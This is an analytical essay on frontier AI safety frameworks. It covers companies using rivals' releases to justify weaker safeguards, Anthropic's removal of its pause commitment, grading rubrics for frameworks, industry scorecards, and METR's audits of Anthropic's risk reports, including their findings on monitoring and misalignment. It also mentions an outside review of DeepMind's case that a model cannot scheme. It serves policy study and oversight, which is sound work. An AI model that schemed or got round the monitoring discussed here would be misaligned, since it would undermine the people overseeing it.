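The total risk from deliberate misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker may know about only the more famous model or find the rival's too hard to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone.

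Accidents are different because ordinary users don't go looking for the most dangerous model. If a second company relaxes its protections against harmful health advice, it puts its own users at risk too, whatever its rival does.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and say that two such models could double the probability. This is almost exactly right if the risks are independent, because the chance of at least one event is then 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With ten such models it would be about 9.6%. The probability would be lower if the same conditions tended to make all the models fail together, and higher if escaped models helped one another.

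Safety standards could erode even if every company made these judgements perfectly. One company might abandon its safeguards and prompt the others to follow quickly, so that the least careful company set the standard for all. Or the decline could be too gradual for anyone to notice. For example, if each company were allowed to add up to 100 deaths to the existing total, ten companies could each add 90 in turn. All ten would stay within the limit, but the total would rise by 900.

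The but-for test offers little protection when attackers could have used either of two companies' models. The attack would still have happened if one of the models had been unavailable, so neither counts as a cause. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. A risk limit that counts competitors' models would need a similar exception.

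### The companies' case

The companies' reasoning has some merit. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a second company's safeguards may prevent few attacks. The safeguards would still cost money and take time, and the company could fall behind the rival that caused the problem. Google DeepMind similarly said in its framework that some measures protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. Williams and colleagues also mention a precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, though those laboratories are strictly regulated.

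Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and to press the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 conditions were stricter. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework containing these conditions as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

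The promise to remain more protective is valuable because two companies that both kept it could not drive each other's standards down. A third company without such a promise could still pull both down almost to its own level. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this, but it relies on the judgement that Williams and colleagues consider difficult.

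### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pause development or deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, although a footnote allowed for exceptions if competitors did not do the same. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards, but security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry.

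Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone.

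The new policy still provides for some delays to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, a difficulty the GovAI brief had identified.

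If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its contribution to it is small, it must explain how it compares with its competitors. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

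Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the original idea of safety frameworks, gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks that if a leading company paused, some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low, but nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 because it had reached this zone, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. He argues that a company that paused in these circumstances would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

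His other reason concerns the risk assessments. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but his account is first-hand evidence of the motivated reasoning that Koessler and colleagues feared. Here it arose with capability thresholds rather than risk estimates.

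In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected major revisions and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. A third critic objected to taking political will as given, and wanted Anthropic to tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable.

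The critics are right about how Anthropic presented the commitment, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression it gave. But whether the change was wise depends on how others would respond to a pause. If rivals would carry on regardless, counting their models in the baseline is accurate. If a pause would persuade some of them to slow down, or governments to act, part of the baseline depends on Anthropic's own choice, so the company can't treat the baseline as fixed.

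Williams and Freund, who had worked on the GovAI brief, came to a cautiously favourable view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that their first reaction was rather negative, but that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. They had thought an actual pause unlikely anyway. They also point out that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards while reserving the right to lower them, whereas it now promises weaker ones and may raise them if other companies do. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new public reports on risk.

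Karnofsky also doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Since then, both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed down for short periods. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. It would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage.

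So a company can hold back for a few weeks without a binding promise. Karnofsky was concerned about pauses that might last years, and these delays don't settle whether a company could sustain one. Both companies also asked for rules that would apply to their rivals. Amodei proposed a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, and OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate. By July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development, because each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Common rules could also set one baseline for every company, so that none could use a rival's release to justify weaker safeguards.

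## A rubric for grading safety frameworks

Alaga and colleagues want graders to judge three things separately: whether a framework would work, whether the company will stick to it, and whether outsiders can check. They separate these because a company can set sensible thresholds and then ignore them, or follow them without anyone outside being able to tell. Their rubric divides the three into seven criteria, with 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

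| Category | Criterion | What graders judge | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Plausible causal path to lower risk; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would it still work if something went wrong or the risks changed? | Safety margins; redundant safeguards; stress tests; revisions |
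| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company realistically keep its commitments? | Difficulty of the commitments; the developer's competence; resources committed |
| Adherence | Compliance | Will staff and managers follow it? | Clear ownership of tasks; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Can the people responsible for it do their jobs? | Access to resources; autonomy |
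| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationale |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do independent people examine it? | Vetting by experts; outside checks on compliance |

Graders score a framework on each criterion using six grades, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They consider how far the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort is in proportion to the stakes. Because of this last consideration, an unchanged framework that earns a B today could earn a D once the company's models become more dangerous.

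The tests can also conflict. Nobody can yet estimate the risk of biological attacks well, so a company that uses the best available method has little room for improvement but still falls short of the criterion. Alaga and colleagues include sample grades to show what a finished assessment might look like, but the grades don't describe any real company.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The simplest is a survey, in which experts read and grade the frameworks. In a Delphi study, the experts also see one another's grades and reasons, and can revise their own over several rounds. In an audit, a smaller team examines the company from inside.

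| Method | Cost | Information | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Low | Mostly public documents | Graders' general opinion of the company affects every grade |
| Delphi study | Medium | Mostly public documents, plus other experts' reasoning | Pressure to agree with the group |
| Audit | High | Internal documents and interviews with staff | Dependence on the company for access, and perhaps for fees |

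Surveys and Delphi studies work well for grading credibility and transparency, which graders can largely judge from the text. They work much less well for compliance and empowerment. If a company hasn't reported a breach, experts who read only the public document will all miss it, and averaging their grades won't correct the error.

### Easy promises and hard ones

A company scores well on feasibility if it makes promises it can keep, which is easiest if it promises little. The credibility criterion is supposed to counteract this.

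Suppose one company promises only to test its models for dangerous biological capabilities and publish the results. It could easily do this, but publishing a worrying result doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model. A second company promises not to train a dangerous model until its security could keep out the best-resourced governments. Keeping this promise would prevent a lot of harm, but the company probably can't do it. Suppose also that graders give both companies a C on the other five criteria.

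| Framework | Credibility | Feasibility | Other five criteria | Average (A = 5, F = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | E (1) | A (5) | C (3) each | 3 |
| Demanding | A (5) | E (1) | C (3) each | 3 |

Both frameworks average exactly a C despite having opposite faults, so the separate grades are more useful than the average. For example, Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause made its policy easier to keep but removed a protection. A grader could raise one grade and lower the other without deciding whether the change was good overall.

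Grades for credibility depend on an "acceptable level" of risk that the rubric doesn't define. Two graders could agree on every fact about a framework and still grade it differently if one would accept 100 added deaths a year and the other only one. Using each company's own limit would be worse, since a company could improve its grade by accepting more risk. The organiser of a survey could fix the ambiguity by stating a level in advance, or by asking graders to grade each framework at several levels.

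### How to combine the grades

An average also lets high grades on other criteria make up for an ineffective framework. Suppose a framework gets an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on the other five. Its average is (2 × 0 + 5 × 5) / 7 = 3.57, close to a B, even though the policy the company would faithfully and transparently follow doesn't work.

Multiplying the three category scores avoids this. If each category's score is the average of its criteria, the framework scores 0 for effectiveness, 5 for adherence and 5 for assurance, so the product is 0. Multiplication also breaks the tie between the modest and demanding frameworks. The modest one scores 2 × 3.67 × 3 = 22 and the demanding one 4 × 2.33 × 3 = 28. But the demanding framework scores higher only because credibility is one of two criteria in its category and feasibility is one of three, which is not a good reason to prefer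 it.

It is also debatable whether assurance should be multiplied with the other factors. A secretive company with excellent safeguards would score zero, even though its models might be quite safe. That makes sense if the score measures how much confidence outsiders can have in the company, but not if it measures risk.

Alaga and colleagues suggest a product of this kind as one option, with a weight on each category. The weights have no effect on the ranking. If *E*, *D* and *S* are the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, then

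(*aE*) × (*bD*) × (*cS*) = *abc* × (*EDS*).

The weights multiply every framework's score by the same number, *abc*, so they don't change the ranking. To make effectiveness count for more, graders would have to use the weights as exponents. For example, a framework that scores 2 for effectiveness and 4 and 3.5 in the other categories has a product of 28, which narrowly beats the 27 of a framework that scores 3 in every category. Doubling the weight on effectiveness makes the products 56 and 54, so the order stays the same. Squaring the effectiveness scores makes them 56 and 81, which reverses the order.

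Alaga and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The criteria are abstract, so a bad grade doesn't tell a company exactly what to change. Some criteria are hard to measure, and judging them takes expertise in AI safety that is scarce outside the companies. The list of criteria may also be incomplete, and the difference between neighbouring grades, such as a C and a D, is a matter of judgement.

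### The grades that exist

Nobody appears to have published grades that use this rubric. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, says that Alaga and colleagues proposed their criteria without applying them, and presents itself as filling that gap. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and their co-authors scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each framework on each criterion, along with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, which addresses the complaint that a letter grade isn't actionable.

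The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%.

A company that copied the best practice in the industry on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study cites this as evidence that companies could already do much better. This inference is reasonable for governance, where the gap is largest (a median of 20% against a possible 75%) and companies can borrow practices from older industries. It is less convincing for the total score, because a practice that one company finds manageable may be hard to combine with 64 others.

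SaferAI measured whether a company had made a commitment, but not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it, which the study lists as limitations. An unrealistic commitment can therefore earn points that it would lose under GovAI's feasibility criterion. SaferAI expects frameworks that score well on its 65 criteria to score well on rubrics like GovAI's too, but this is untested.

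The Future of Life Institute uses a method closer to GovAI's survey. For its summer 2026 index, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including questionnaire answers from five of them. A panel of seven experts then gave letter grades in six domains, including safety frameworks. Each expert graded only some domains and could weigh the indicators freely. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

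| Company | Grade for safety framework, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D− |
| Alibaba | D− |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

Many of the panel's criticisms fit GovAI's categories. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group, which would lower the company's grade for empowerment. Reviewers also complained that Google DeepMind had no audit mechanism and that xAI had no defined decision-maker. Z.ai and Alibaba had not published frameworks but still got a D−, partly because they had dedicated safety teams.

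Without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. If one of four graders gave a domain a D instead of a B, the average would fall by half a point, enough to turn a B− into a C. The index also lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

Both assessments put Anthropic first, but they are not independent. The institute took its four indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI, although its own panel decided the grades. Robert Trager, who joined the panel for this edition, is also GovAI's international governance lead.

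Anthropic's B− from the institute looks much better than its 34% from SaferAI mainly because the two used different standards. SaferAI used practice in other high-risk industries as its benchmark, while the institute's experts used their own judgement to grade on a general scale. Neither score measures how likely Anthropic's models are to cause a catastrophe.

The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. But a company may not follow its own safeguards everywhere, and a closer reading of its framework would not reveal that. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months.

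### Reviews from inside

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest so far to the audits that Alaga and colleagues had in mind, though METR examined the company's arguments about risk rather than grading its framework. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic gave METR an internal version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covers misalignment among other risks.

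Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

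This is why a framework's grade may not match a model's risk. A company with mediocre safeguards may pose little risk while its models can't do much damage, but the same safeguards may be inadequate a year later.

The review was limited, however. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could also veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. Still, a company's veto gives an auditor a reason to be gentle, even if the company never uses it.

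Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026, when it began giving six METR staff roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto METR's published analysis of risk. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings.

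The first results came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the public report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic admitted in the private version that it might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Someone grading only the public version could not have known how close the speed-up was to a factor of two.

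Readers still had to take much of this on trust. In a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions but reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, especially for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's reasoning.

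They therefore have to rely on the auditor's independence, which some people doubt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accounting rules would disqualify an auditor with such ties, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. These are good reasons to want a second auditor and a legal right of access. But METR has published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, which counts against the stronger claim that its reviews are meaningless.

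Another outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports important gaps, which the reviewers attribute to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind. They also worry that publishing criticism could discourage companies from sharing such arguments. Voluntary audits carry this risk because they expose the companies most willing to share information to criticism.

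### Checking compliance

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea of an audit further. Its lead author is at GovAI, and Schuett is a co-author. The paper distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews by May 2025.

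A compliance review would provide much better evidence than a survey for one part of GovAI's rubric. But it would provide little evidence of effectiveness, and the modest company in the example above would pass easily.

The design of the review matters a lot. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks at organisation charts and public documents, and the company tells the public only that a review took place. In the most thorough version, accountants and AI experts also interview staff, inspect technical systems and check a detailed list of controls every year. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

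The cheapest version would give the public almost no assurance, because a company that failed its review could make the same announcement as one that passed. The review might still help the company internally if the board saw the findings. Staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they haven't reported to their managers, though they may also censor themselves.

Reviews take up staff time, and reviewers who handle security details could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest tracking which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see. They note that reviews can improve security by finding weaknesses, so the net effect could be positive.

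### Have grades changed what companies do?

Alaga and colleagues hoped that grades would encourage a race to the top. Some companies' overall grades have risen since the first Future of Life Institute index in 2024. Anthropic got a C that year, and Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai) all got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post relaying an IEEE Spectrum article. By summer 2026, Anthropic had risen to a C+ and Meta from an F to a D+.

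The more recent trend is worse. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta's overall grade rose, while those of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. All four had received public grades throughout. xAI had answered the institute's questionnaire before but didn't return it this time.

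Grades may have prevented an even larger retreat, but nobody has a comparison group of ungraded companies to test this. Where frameworks did become more detailed, the law is at least as good an explanation, since the institute notes that companies updated them as American and European deadlines approached. The law can also push companies towards modest promises, because a company can reduce its risk of being fined by committing to less as well as by complying better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

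Detailed reviews have a clearer effect than grades, at least on companies' documents. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the company to update the public version to match the later one. It expected a similar update in May, after reviewing the company's February report on automated research (METR, 2026). A company can more easily correct a report in response to a specific objection than in response to a C+. But a better-argued report doesn't necessarily mean a safer model, and neither case shows that Anthropic delayed a release or added a safeguard because of METR's reviews.
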